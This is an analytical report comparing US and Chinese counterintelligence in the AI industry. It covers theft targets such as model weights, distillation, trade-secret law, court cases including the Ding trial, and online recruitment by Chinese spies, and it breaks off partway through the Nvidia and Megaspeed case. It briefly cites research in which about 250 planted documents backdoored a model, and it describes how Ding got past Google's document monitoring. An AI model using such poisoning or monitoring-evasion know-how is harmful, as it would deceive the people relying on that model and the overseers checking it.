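# Counterintelligence in the AI sector: how the United States and China compare

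## What counterintelligence covers, and what there is to steal in AI

Counterintelligence is the work of finding, blocking and exploiting spying by foreign intelligence services. For most of the twentieth century, governments held most of the secrets at stake, such as war plans, codes and weapons designs. In artificial intelligence (AI), however, private companies build the most capable systems and hold most of what a rival state would want to know about them. These frontier AI companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. DeepSeek is among their Chinese rivals.

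The United States and China spy on each other's technology sectors, and each tries to stop the other. Many American officials and analysts think the contest is lopsided, with American AI companies open and poorly defended and China's closed and watched by the state. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, testimony to the House intelligence committee in the summer of 2026, Feith said that employees of the leading American AI companies travel, change jobs, publish research and work with outside contractors, and that this openness "helps drive American innovation while also creating a massive attack surface." He may well be right, but calling the contest lopsided involves several claims that need different evidence.

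### Counterintelligence and its neighbours

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2023) defines counterintelligence as information and activities meant to protect against espionage, sabotage and assassination by or for foreign governments. Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that governs American intelligence agencies, has a wider definition, which the federal standards agency NIST reproduces in its glossary entry *counterintelligence*. It adds the verbs identify, deceive, exploit and disrupt. A company that catches an employee passing documents to a foreign government will normally cut off his access the same day. A counterintelligence service might prefer to leave him in place for a while, so that it can identify the people he meets and deceive the foreign government by letting him take documents with errors in them.

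Cybersecurity protects computer systems against any attacker, and a defender can patch a server without knowing who was probing it. Counterintelligence starts with identifying which intelligence service is spying, what it is after, and whom it is using. Some of the spying involves no computers, as when a recruiter befriends an engineer at a conference. The two fields overlap when state hackers break into a system.

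Export control limits what companies may sell abroad. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), the Chinese company Huawei used shell companies to buy about two million chip dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside a finished chip, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC after American controls took effect. These purchases evaded the controls but did not require anyone to steal a secret. Feith argues that the fields are merging. He wants a single strategy to close every route to advanced chips, from open purchase and remote rental to smuggling, theft and production inside China, and he thinks the bureaucratic label matters less than the outcome. That is reasonable for an official deciding how to spend a budget, but the label matters when comparing the two countries' counterintelligence, because a smuggled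 chip is evidence about customs enforcement, not evidence that a Chinese agent works inside an American company.

Ordinary commercial secrecy relies on confidentiality agreements, locked doors and lawsuits against former employees. These measures work fairly well against a competitor subject to the same courts, but much less well against a thief who has a government's money and can go home to a country beyond their reach.

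The hardest question is which lawful behaviour counterintelligence should cover. Anna Puglisi (2023), formerly the US National Counterintelligence Officer for East Asia, told a Senate committee that China acquires technology by legal, illegal and "extralegal" means. In her account, the legal means include conferences, company purchases and university enrolment, the illegal ones include computer intrusion and breach of contract, and the extralegal ones include professional associations and technology-transfer forums. She said that scientists, students and businesspeople do much of the collecting, not intelligence officers, and that a defence aimed only at officers and illegal acts would fail. If she is right, counterintelligence in the narrow sense misses a large part of the problem. But widening it has a drawback because, as Puglisi acknowledged, the great majority of people of Chinese ethnicity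 play no part in any of this and come under suspicion anyway.

That price has an arithmetical side. The base rate is the share of a group that has a given trait before anyone tests for it. Suppose 5 of a company's 10,000 employees secretly work for a foreign service, and a screening method catches all 5 while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. The company now has about 105 suspects, of whom 100 are innocent. (The numbers are invented. Nobody has published the real ones.)

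### Who does the work

The United States has never had a single counterintelligence service. Michelle Van Cleave (2023), who led national counterintelligence under President George W. Bush, describes a division of labour that dates from the 1940s, in which the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) handles domestic security, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) covers the needs of foreign intelligence collection, and the armed services protect military operations.

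The FBI is the main counterintelligence agency for an AI company in San Francisco. It leads counterintelligence investigations on American soil and has a counterintelligence task force in each of its 56 field offices. Joshua Obstfeld, an executive in its counterintelligence division, said on an FBI podcast that companies have become targets because a lot of innovation has always happened outside government, which can more easily protect the secrets it controls. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the CIA conducts counterintelligence abroad. In the classic form of this work, a source inside a foreign intelligence service reveals whom that service has recruited.

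The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, calls itself the "center of gravity" of the American counterintelligence effort. It writes the national strategy, ranks the threats, coordinates budgets and briefs companies. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC)* (2018) says the center has no authority to run investigations or operations. Alan Kohler, as the FBI's assistant director for counterintelligence, told CyberWire that NCSC writes the policy and the FBI puts it into action.

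China keeps most of these jobs in one ministry, the Ministry of State Security (MSS), which is its main civilian service for both foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. According to Greitens (2025), in *Counter-Espionage and State Security*, the Communist Party created it in 1983 by merging the police ministry's counterintelligence department with the party's own investigation department, partly out of fear that opening the economy would let foreign spies in. The MSS has had a domestic focus since its founding. Joske and Jeon (2025), in *Redesigning state security*, count at least 20 numbered bureaus. One hunts foreign spies inside China and has police powers. Another gathers information on foreign intelligence services and tries to recruit their employees. An American equivalent would combine the FBI's counterintelligence division with a good part of the CIA.

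Provincial state security departments operate under the ministry. Joske (2023), in *State security departments*, describes them as particularly active in foreign operations, and several are notorious for hacking. An American company that attracts Chinese state interest may therefore be dealing with one province's office, which has its own networks and priorities, rather than directly with Beijing. Reforms in 2016 and 2017 moved control of these offices from provincial governments to the ministry.

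Outsiders know less about the structure of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) than the organisation charts suggest. Joske and Jeon found at least six published accounts of it that contradict one another, and no official chart has ever surfaced. Confident claims about which MSS bureau did what therefore deserve some suspicion.

The Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has its own spies. The Intelligence Bureau of its Joint Staff Department runs its human sources. In 2016, Peter Mattis told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the bureau and the MSS were the two principal services running human sources against the United States. Most of the PLA's hackers belong to the Cyberspace Force, created in April 2024.

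Sources disagree about whether the PLA's hackers still target companies. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to restrain hacking for commercial gain. Costello (2025), drawing on thousands of recruitment notices, procurement documents and similar records in *The Cyberspace Force*, thinks the military's hackers did change around then. They had been known for "smash and grab" theft of corporate secrets and now appear to concentrate on conventional intelligence targets and on preparing for war, including by getting into American infrastructure. The U.S. Department of Defense, by contrast, accuses the PLA of systematically targeting American intellectual property. Both could be true, since Costello is writing only about cyber units and the department about everything the PLA collects. But the cases the department lists beside its accusation involve military secrets and alleged hackers for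 hire, not a theft from an AI company. Greitens reports a judgement among analysts that groups tied to the MSS have probably overtaken the military's in sophistication and breadth. On this evidence, I think a hacker who gets inside a frontier AI company on China's behalf is more likely to work for, or sell to, the MSS than the PLA.

### What there is to take

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model, given enough chips, without having paid to train it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. The thief could be an insider, such as an employee or contractor, who misuses authorised access, or a hacker who breaks into the systems of the company or its cloud provider. Companies can reduce the risk through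 compartmentation, which limits each person's access to what their work requires.

A stolen copy of a model soon goes out of date, however. The company will replace the model within months, and the stolen file does not show how to build the next one. In April 2026, Andrew Lohn's *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* put Chinese models about half a year behind the leading American ones. By that estimate, one successful theft of weights saves a Chinese developer roughly six months. Penetration, which is lasting access to an organisation's secrets through a person or a compromised system, is appealing because it gives the spy the next model too.

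Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods and know-how for training better models or training them more cheaply. They can be in code or internal documents, which a thief can copy. Some are simple enough for a researcher to remember, such as the fact that one approach works and that a year spent on three others produced nothing useful.

Chip designs are also files, but they are much less useful on their own. The Department of Defense reports that Chinese government institutions pursue both the intellectual property and the staff of leading AI chip companies, by licit and illicit means, to help Chinese firms reverse-engineer foreign chips. Lohn illustrates why the staff matter with the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. Building one is hard even with stolen designs, and keeping it running takes decades of experience that teams of engineers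 carry in their heads.

This is tacit skill, which people can't fully write down. Anyone who wants it usually has to hire someone who has it. Hiring is mostly legal, which makes it awkward for counterintelligence. An engineer who takes a better-paid job in Shenzhen and brings only his experience has stolen nothing. The Department of Defense counts more than 200 Chinese talent programmes and says their activity ranges from open, lawful recruitment to covert theft. Lohn mentions coercion as well as money.

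However, hackers may soon be able to steal some of the expertise that once required hiring a team. Lohn points out that companies are now writing down their processes and institutional knowledge so that AI agents can use them, and a hacker can copy whatever they write down.

Business plans are a more modest target. Obstfeld defines intelligence as information that somebody needs to make a decision, and many of a rival government's decisions depend on what an American AI company will release, how many chips it has ordered, and whether its unreleased model is as good as rumoured. Lohn gave the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that outsiders could not try when he testified. He argued that China could learn what it was capable of only by stealing it. He also named a target that few lists include, the AI companies' backlog of thousands of newly discovered software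 flaws, each of which could let an attacker into somebody's computers until it is patched.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. It needs no break-in, since a customer account is enough to start. Feith treats it as a threat on a level with hacking and insiders because a rival may reproduce important abilities without obtaining the weights. Lohn explained that it is also the least settled of these threats in law, as it is uncertain whether distillation violates the main federal anti-hacking statute, copyright law or the law on economic espionage. In October 2026, members of both parties in Congress proposed that NIST write guidance on countering distillation, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

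### What a prosecutor must prove

American law has two separate crimes for stealing a trade secret. The general one is trade-secret theft, section 1832 of Title 18 of the US Code, which covers stealing for anyone's commercial benefit. A prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that:

- the information was a trade secret, meaning that its owner took reasonable measures to protect it and that it had economic value because others did not know it and could not readily find it out;
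- the defendant knowingly took, copied or passed it on without authorisation, or received it knowing that someone had stolen it;
- the defendant intended the economic benefit to go to someone other than the owner;
- the defendant intended or knew that the theft would injure the owner;
- the secret related to a product or service in, or intended for, interstate or foreign commerce.

Economic espionage, section 1831, also requires a trade secret and a knowing theft. Instead of the other three requirements for trade-secret theft, the prosecutor must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, a foreign instrumentality or a foreign agent. The benefit need not be economic. An "instrumentality" can be a company, if a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors it. The maximum prison term for an individual is 15 years, compared with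 10 for trade-secret theft. Both sections cover attempts and conspiracies. Prosecutors can charge both offences over the same documents, as they did with the former Google engineer Leon Ding, whom a jury convicted on both kinds of charge in January 2026, according to Feith.

Neither crime requires the involvement of an intelligence service. An engineer can commit economic espionage by copying files in the hope of impressing a Chinese ministry, even if no intelligence officer has ever contacted them. A conviction under section 1831 therefore establishes that the defendant intended or knew that the offense would benefit a foreign state, but does not by itself establish that the MSS ran the operation. A conviction under section 1832 does not show whether a state was involved. The state may have had no role, or prosecutors may have had evidence of one that was too weak or too secret to use in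 court.

Several Chinese AI companies publish their model weights for anyone to download. Because a trade secret must be reasonably protected, weights no longer qualify as one once they are published, and nobody can steal them in the legal sense.

### Three questions inside one claim

Court cases, intrusions and leaks offer some evidence of whether the United States or China penetrates the other more, but the best penetrations stay secret. A conviction shows both that one side tried to spy and that the other caught the spy, so a long list of convictions in American courts could reflect heavy Chinese spying or good American police work. The United States also spies on China. Greitens recounts that shortly before Xi Jinping took power in 2012, Chinese authorities reportedly broke up a significant network of American informants, some of them inside the MSS.

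The think tank ITIF (2025) holds that US counterintelligence capacity is eroding as the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security shift their priorities. A retired FBI analyst argues in The Cipher Brief's *Facing Threats in the 'Fourth Era' of American Counterintelligence* that threats are outpacing the government's efforts to adapt. If both are right, the United States defends worse than it used to, or worse than it should, but not necessarily worse than China. Comparing the two countries would require knowing how often foreign services get into Chinese companies, and China's closed system hides such failures.

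Which country has more to lose from theft depends on what each is trying to do with AI. In his testimony, Lohn warns against assuming that China wants what America wants. American companies, in his account, are racing to build the most capable systems regardless of cost, aiming to replace much human labour and to develop AI that improves itself. Chinese companies are competing for wide adoption. They give away models that are good enough for many purposes and cheap to develop, which undercuts the market for American services and weakens the leverage America gets from being the world's supplier. Even large American companies use these models, because they can run them on their own servers.

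Lohn describes mixed Chinese motives for theft. China blocks American AI services and, according to Lohn, had bought none of the advanced chips that Washington had recently cleared for sale, apparently because it preferred to build up its own industry. It also has reason to distrust a stolen model, because someone who steals weights cannot easily check them for hidden triggers. Lohn cites research in which about 250 planted documents were enough to put one into a model. Yet Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of chips, he says, and all three leading American developers have accused Chinese rivals of training on their models' outputs. He thinks the motive to steal is growing, mainly because the best models now give an advantage in hacking.

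The United States could spy more successfully than China and still lose more, if what China takes from American companies is worth more than what the United States learns in China. China could protect its AI companies poorly and still lose little, because their best-known models are free to download. Its remaining secrets are how many chips a company actually has, where they came from, what the company does for the military, and what the state plans to do next. This is an inference from Lohn's account, not something he argues. If it is correct, American spies have much more reason to recruit a source in a Chinese company's purchasing department than to copy its model.

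## Court records: prosecutions over American AI and chip secrets

Criminal trials provide the strongest evidence about the theft of American AI secrets, because prosecutors must prove every element of an offence and defence lawyers can challenge the evidence. The fullest record comes from the trial of Linwei (Leon) Ding, a former Google engineer convicted in January 2026. In August the judge threw out his convictions for economic espionage but let those for trade-secret theft stand.

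### What Ding took, and how

Ding joined Google in May 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres, and the job gave him authorised access to confidential documents about them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists seven categories of stolen secrets. They covered the design of Google's own AI chips, the systems it builds around chips bought from another company, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, but not model weights. The files were still valuable because a company that buys ten thousand chips must get them to train a single model together, and few engineers have done that.

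Ding copied text or screenshots from Google's internal documents into the Notes app on his company MacBook, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those to a personal Google account. Google's monitoring software looked for details such as a document's author and internal folder. A member of Google's security team testified at the trial that copying and pasting removed these details, according to The Wire China, a news outlet covering Chinese business. Ding uploaded his first 129 files on 21 May 2022 and stopped on 2 May 2023. The government counted 1,255 documents totalling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors claimed the documents contained 105 trade secrets.

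Google took more than 19 months to discover those uploads. It nearly found them in December 2023, when its security team noticed that Ding had uploaded another 66 files to a second personal account while in China. An investigator questioned him by video call on 8 December. Ding said he had no plans to leave Google and signed a statement that he had deleted everything confidential, and the investigator closed the case.

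At Ding's request, a colleague had been scanning his badge at his California office while he was away. According to the indictment, Google's safeguards included an alert for when an employee's badge and network connection appear in different places. The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the mismatch in Ding's case.

A tip exposed Ding in late December, when an unidentified person told Google that he had pitched his own start-up to investors in Beijing. Google suspended his access and searched its logs, which had recorded the uploads all along. By then Ding had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January, and agents broke down his front door the next morning.

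### His business in China

Ding had been looking for work in China, and a recruiter introduced him to six companies between 2021 and early 2022, without success. In May 2022, the month of the first uploads, he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up. In June, Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800). He spent the following winter in China and met investors on Rongshu's behalf while still on Google's payroll.

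By the end of May 2023, Ding had left Rongshu and was running his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to sell software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, and listed as a reference a Google vice president who had never met him. Prosecutors said Ding had created the email address he gave for the vice president. MiraclePlus accepted him and took a 7 percent stake. In his slides for its investor day in November, he promised to "replicate and upgrade" the computing platform he had worked on at Google.

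Chinese state bodies appear mostly in the last few months of the story. In early November 2023 Ding wrote that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, was willing to invest 10 million yuan in Zhisuan if the incubator's founder took part too. He met officials of a government-sponsored technology zone in Chongqing. His list of prospective customers included a state-owned supercomputer maker and a government think tank. In an application to a Shanghai talent programme around the start of December, he wrote that his product would help China match the rest of the world in computing infrastructure.

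### Why the espionage convictions fell

The trial lasted 11 days. Ding's lawyers described him as a diligent note-taker who wanted to start a company, as many engineers in Silicon Valley do. In closing, one of them told jurors that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). A defence expert found it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the documents. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the files to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them.

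That gap matters somewhat, because the FBI had searched his devices and accounts and would probably have found an email with attachments. But the search would not have uncovered a conversation. In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to brief the company's software team on Google's internal document library, and asked whether the material was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that an employee's knowledge was not once the employee had left. American law is stricter, since memorised information can still be a trade secret, but a theft that involves no files is very hard to prove.

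The jury took about three hours to convict the former Google engineer on all 14 counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each category of secret. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

Before the trial, Ding argued that he could not have committed economic espionage because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Courthouse News reported that Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument because the statute contains no such requirement. Prosecutors therefore had to prove only that Ding intended or knew that the Chinese state would benefit.

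Prosecutors failed on that element, in large part because of timing. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria pointed out that Ding had finished uploading the secrets by the spring of 2023, while the evidence of his interest in state partners came from September and October. That later interest did not prove that he had a state partner in mind when he took the documents, and the judge told prosecutors that they had never connected the two. The indictment shows the same weakness. The earliest of Ding's acts listed under its heading on intent dates from 17 November 2023, more than six months after the last of the main uploads.

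Prosecutors first argued that a reasonable jury could infer that Ding was planning to work with state bodies by May 2022. Judge Chhabria called that inference a "real stretch". Prosecutors also pointed to December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files from his cloud account to his laptop. He was certainly courting state customers by then, and they argued that the download was part of one continuing crime. Chhabria replied that they had not presented it to the jury as a theft. Ding's lawyer said that a few sentences at trial could have fixed the problem. If he is right, these counts might have survived on the same facts had the government argued them differently.

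Later that month, the judge refused to acquit Ding of the theft charges or give him a new trial. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports that the judge found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. On 20 August the judge acquitted Ding of all seven counts of economic espionage, ruling that no rational jury could have found the required intent or knowledge beyond reasonable doubt. Under that demanding test, a judge who merely disagrees with a jury must let its verdict stand.

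MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the order. Judge Chhabria saw no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone who did. The evidence suggested only that Ding formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" in the last months of 2023. The distinction between profiting from a government and benefiting it is open to challenge, since a customer usually gains something from what it buys, but the argument from timing is harder to rebut.

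Ding's clumsiness also helped him. In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, lawyers Christine Adams and Brown (2026) cite the ruling as an example of how a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's phrase "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, with a fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, MLex). Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, a total of five Chinese entities (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade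 secret theft*). The department did not need to prove its case to a jury because sanctions are an executive decision.

A court found that Ding stole Google's trade secrets for his own company. Officials alleged that he did it for China's government, but the court held that they had not proved it. Nobody alleged in court that the Ministry of State Security (MSS) recruited him. His case is therefore poor evidence of Chinese intelligence work, though it is good evidence that one engineer could take trade secrets from a frontier AI company for a year without being stopped.

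### A case with an intelligence officer in it

Yanjun Xu's conviction is an example of proven state direction, though the case did not involve AI. Xu, a deputy division director in the MSS's Jiangsu provincial department, targeted GE Aviation, an American maker of jet engines. He sought secrets about its composite fan blades and casings, which Chinese manufacturers wanted to learn to make.

Xu approached the company through an invitation that an engineer could accept without suspecting anything. In 2017 a Chinese university invited one of GE Aviation's engineers to give a talk in Nanjing and paid his travel costs and a fee of $3,500. The engineer met Xu there, who used a false name and claimed to work for a provincial science association. Xu's requests grew more specific only after the visit.

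The FBI learned of the trip and persuaded the engineer to cooperate. With help from agents and the company, he kept corresponding with Xu and sent him a document marked proprietary. Xu then asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop. GE Aviation prepared an edited list, and Xu proposed meeting in Europe, where he hoped to copy material from the laptop. He travelled to Belgium in April 2018, where police arrested him at the request of the United States. He was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial.

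In November 2021 a federal jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu of conspiring and attempting to commit both economic espionage and trade-secret theft. He received a 20-year prison sentence, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2024. A few months later the United States returned him to China in a prisoner exchange.

Prosecutors in Xu's case hardly had to argue about who would benefit, because he worked for the Chinese state and his job was to collect intelligence for it. With an engineer such as Ding, they have to infer intent from slides and chat messages. The FBI also had months to shape the evidence against Xu, because it was directing the engineer in that case while the crime was still in progress. In Ding's case, Google called in the FBI two days before his flight.

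### When the beneficiary belongs to the state

China's state-owned companies fall between private start-ups and intelligence officers in their ties to the state. Stealing for one of them can count as economic espionage, but prosecutors have struggled to win these cases.

The American company Micron is one of the few large makers of the memory chips that computers use while running programs, which AI data centres need in great numbers. In 2018 American prosecutors charged the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, the Chinese state-owned company Fujian Jinhua and three individuals over the theft of Micron's designs and production methods. Fujian Jinhua was paying UMC to develop memory technology for it. UMC had hired engineers from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary, and prosecutors alleged that one of them brought more than 900 confidential files with him on storage drives and in a personal cloud account. Taiwanese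 investigators had searched UMC's offices in 2017.

UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in October 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. As part of the deal, prosecutors dropped the economic espionage charge against it, and UMC agreed to help them against Fujian Jinhua, the state-owned partner that was waiting for the technology. In February 2024 a federal judge, sitting without a jury, acquitted Fujian Jinhua of all charges because the government had not proved its case. The acquittal leaves open what Fujian Jinhua's managers knew, but it means the case is not a proven instance of Chinese state theft, though it often appears in lists of them.

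Prosecutors did better against Walter Liew, a California businessman who sold trade secrets of the chemical company DuPont to state-owned companies in China. A jury convicted him in 2014, and an appeals court upheld the verdict three years later. Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage* (2017) identifies the case as the first federal jury conviction under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. It was clear whom Liew intended to benefit because he had found state-owned buyers and taken their money.

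The government also charged one of those buyers, the state-owned Pangang Group, and pursued the case for many years without obtaining a verdict, although it convicted the man in California who sold to the company. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports that the Justice Department dropped the charges against Pangang for good on 13 July 2026. Five and a half weeks after the dismissal, Chhabria, in the same federal district, acquitted Ding of economic espionage.

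### Engineers on their way to a competitor

Most thefts of this kind can be explained without state involvement. Xiaolang Zhang worked on Apple's secret self-driving car project, which depended on AI to interpret sensor data. When he returned from paternity leave in April 2018, he told his supervisor that he was moving to China to work for Xpeng, an electric-car start-up. Apple's security team found that he had downloaded large amounts of confidential material shortly beforehand, and that cameras had recorded him carrying hardware out of a laboratory during his leave. Federal agents arrested him at San Jose airport that July, before a flight to China.

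Zhang pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2022 and received 120 days in prison. Prosecutors did not charge him with economic espionage or accuse Xpeng of any wrongdoing. They also charged two other engineers from the same Apple project, one in 2019 and one in 2023. The second had flown to China years earlier, the night after agents searched his home, and an American court cannot try him unless he returns.

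Like Ding, Zhang collected documents he could access through his job while arranging a future in China, and he had a plane ticket when the FBI arrived. Ambition and a better offer are enough to explain what both men did. A Chinese intelligence service could still benefit later by approaching an engineer who is already in Shenzhen with a laptop full of designs, and that approach would be unlikely to come up in an American court.

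In November 2026 a New York jury convicted a far larger defendant, the telecommunications and chip company Huawei, on 10 of 12 counts, including conspiracy to steal trade secrets. Huawei has said it will appeal. The jury acquitted it of racketeering conspiracy, which EconoTimes' *Huawei rejects US conviction for trade secret theft and fraud* describes as one of the two counts carrying the heaviest penalties. American officials have long suspected Huawei of close ties to the Chinese state, but the trade-secret verdict does not settle whether it has them.

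### Cases that do not involve China

In October 2026, Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, was accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room at OpenAI. He has not been convicted, and his nationality is not evidence that the Saudi government or anyone else asked him to do it. The caution that applies to Ding applies more strongly here, because Ding had a trial. If a court finds that Alfozan planted the device, the case will add a method that file monitoring would miss. People in meetings discuss which experiments failed and what the company will try next, and a recorder picks that up without anyone opening a document.

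A company that watched only its Chinese employees would miss some attempts to steal chip secrets. An Israeli citizen working in Arizona pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal sensitive semiconductor design data and was sentenced to time served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

Prosecutors' attention may also affect which cases reach court. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, Chhabria said at a hearing in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that the government would not have charged Ding if another country had been involved. He did not dismiss the charges on that ground, and a judge's hunch is weak evidence. But if investigators look harder at engineers with ties to China, they will find more thefts among them than among equally dishonest colleagues, and court records will overstate the difference between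 the groups.

### The thieves who do not reach court

Every engineer convicted in these cases did something conspicuous. Ding promoted Google's technology on stage in Beijing. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that other cases show similar behaviour, "but not quite as blatantly". Zhang told his supervisor which competitor he was joining. Even Xu, a professional intelligence officer, travelled to a country where he was then arrested.

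A competent intelligence service would want an insider under its direction to stay in his job. He would have little reason to found a company or apply to a talent programme, and he might never copy a file that he could describe from memory. The traces that exposed Ding and Zhang came from their preparations to leave, so prosecutions for theft by departing employees are bound to miss the people a counterintelligence service worries about most.

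Even when the FBI finds such a person, it may not want a trial. A prosecution can reveal how investigators learned of the spying, and a source inside a foreign service may be worth more than one conviction. The scarcity of court cases involving MSS officers inside American AI companies is therefore consistent with there being very few such officers or many. But American courts have not yet shown that Chinese intelligence is running agents in the frontier AI companies. In Ding's case, which came closest, the judge found no evidence that even his business partners worked for the state.

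## Intelligence findings made public: recruitment approaches and the Nvidia case

Intelligence agencies know about some spying that never reaches a court, and in 2026 American officials made part of it public. They described how Chinese recruiters approach people online. They also told reporters that the Ministry of State Security (MSS) had an asset close to the head of Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips. An asset is someone who gives an intelligence service information or help, paid or unpaid. Some of these claims come from a sworn affidavit and others from anonymous officials, and no defence lawyer has yet challenged them at trial.

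### From a job advertisement to a source

On 3 June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint bulletin. It warned that Chinese spies use professional networking sites to recruit people with access to classified information, according to the South China Morning Post's *US and ‘Five Eyes’ allies warn of LinkedIn China spying threat* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *China’s LinkedIn Espionage Is Only Getting More Advanced* (2026) calls the bulletin unprecedented. A week later the FBI seized 13 websites of supposed consulting firms, alleging that Chinese intelligence operatives were behind them. The alleged campaign dates to November 2023, according to Defense One's *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say* (2026).

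Recruiters begin by finding people worth approaching. LinkedIn makes this easier because profiles often list a person's employer and past projects, and sometimes their security clearance. The fake firms advertised jobs on LinkedIn and other hiring platforms to attract candidates. They used stolen or invented identities and AI-generated photographs to look genuine, according to the FBI affidavit that SecurityWeek quotes.

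The recruiter next offers an easy, well-paid task. FDD's *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China’s Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026) reports that the advertised roles were vague and that the operators asked recruits to write national security assessments. A report on a public topic shows the recruiter what the writer knows and how they respond to money, though it seems harmless to the writer. An invited talk can serve the same purpose, as it did when Yanjun Xu approached the GE Aviation engineer.

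The requests then become more specific. The fake firms pressed applicants for exclusive or insider information, according to News Times' *US seizes 13 website domains tied to alleged Chinese intelligence collection* (2026). The operators paid through cryptocurrency and online payment systems that hid their identities. By this point the recruit may have several payments to explain to an employer, which the recruiter can use as a threat. Magnier's *FBI disables 13 Chinese suspected spying websites targeting US officials* (2026) quotes Roman Rozhavsky, who heads the FBI's Counterintelligence and Espionage Division, as saying that Chinese services try to "trick, recruit, or coerce" people with clearances.

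The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegation "entirely fabricated". The people behind the websites also denied that any foreign government was involved, according to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes 13 websites linked to alleged Chinese intelligence-gathering effort*. A judge can approve a seizure on probable cause after hearing only the government's side, so the seizures are much weaker evidence than Xu's conviction. Prosecutors also said the scheme had persuaded some American officials to sell sensitive information.

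Online recruitment is also cheap and safe for the recruiter. Xu risked arrest by travelling to meet his target, but someone running a fake consulting firm never needs to leave China. The International Business Times' *FBI Shut Down 13 Suspected Chinese Spy Websites* (2026) reports that researchers had found more than 100 other suspected recruitment sites by November, so the shutdown probably did little lasting damage to the recruitment effort. Former intelligence officials warned in the same article that federal job cuts may have given recruiters new openings.

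The seized sites targeted people with government and military backgrounds, not AI researchers, but the same method could easily be used in the AI sector. Someone posing as an investor could pay an engineer at a frontier AI company for an hour's conversation about industry trends and ask along the way which training methods her company had tried and abandoned.

Winton and Jarvie (2026), in *China’s spy network in the Golden State*, report that Chinese spies cultivate the heads of California's technology companies and contact students at universities such as Stanford through social media. One of their sources is James Gaylord, a retired FBI supervisor who led counterintelligence in the state. He warns wealthy executives that a much younger woman who finds them fascinating is probably interested in what they have access to. His account draws on long experience but doesn't establish how often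 such approaches happen or succeed.

Some spies volunteer. Warnings about suspicious job offers would not have stopped Dongfan Chung, an aerospace engineer who worked on the space shuttle. In 1979 he sent documents to a professor in China, then wrote to ask what else he could do for his homeland. FBI agents searched his house about 27 years later and found more than 250,000 pages. In 2009 a court convicted him of economic espionage and acting as an agent of China.

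### The Nvidia case by date

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that builds data centres in Southeast Asia and rents out their computing power. Its customers include the Chinese technology company Alibaba. American rules bar Nvidia from shipping its best data-centre chips to China, but a Chinese company can use the same chips by renting them abroad.

In 2024, Megaspeed began buying Nvidia chips, and it went on to buy billions of dollars' worth. The purchases surprised many people in the industry because the company had no visible track record, according to TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026). A photo from around that time shows Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen and Megaspeed executive, at a bar in Taipei with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. The same year, the US Commerce and Justice Departments noticed what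 they called "suspicious activity" and began investigating whether Megaspeed's chips were reaching forbidden destinations.

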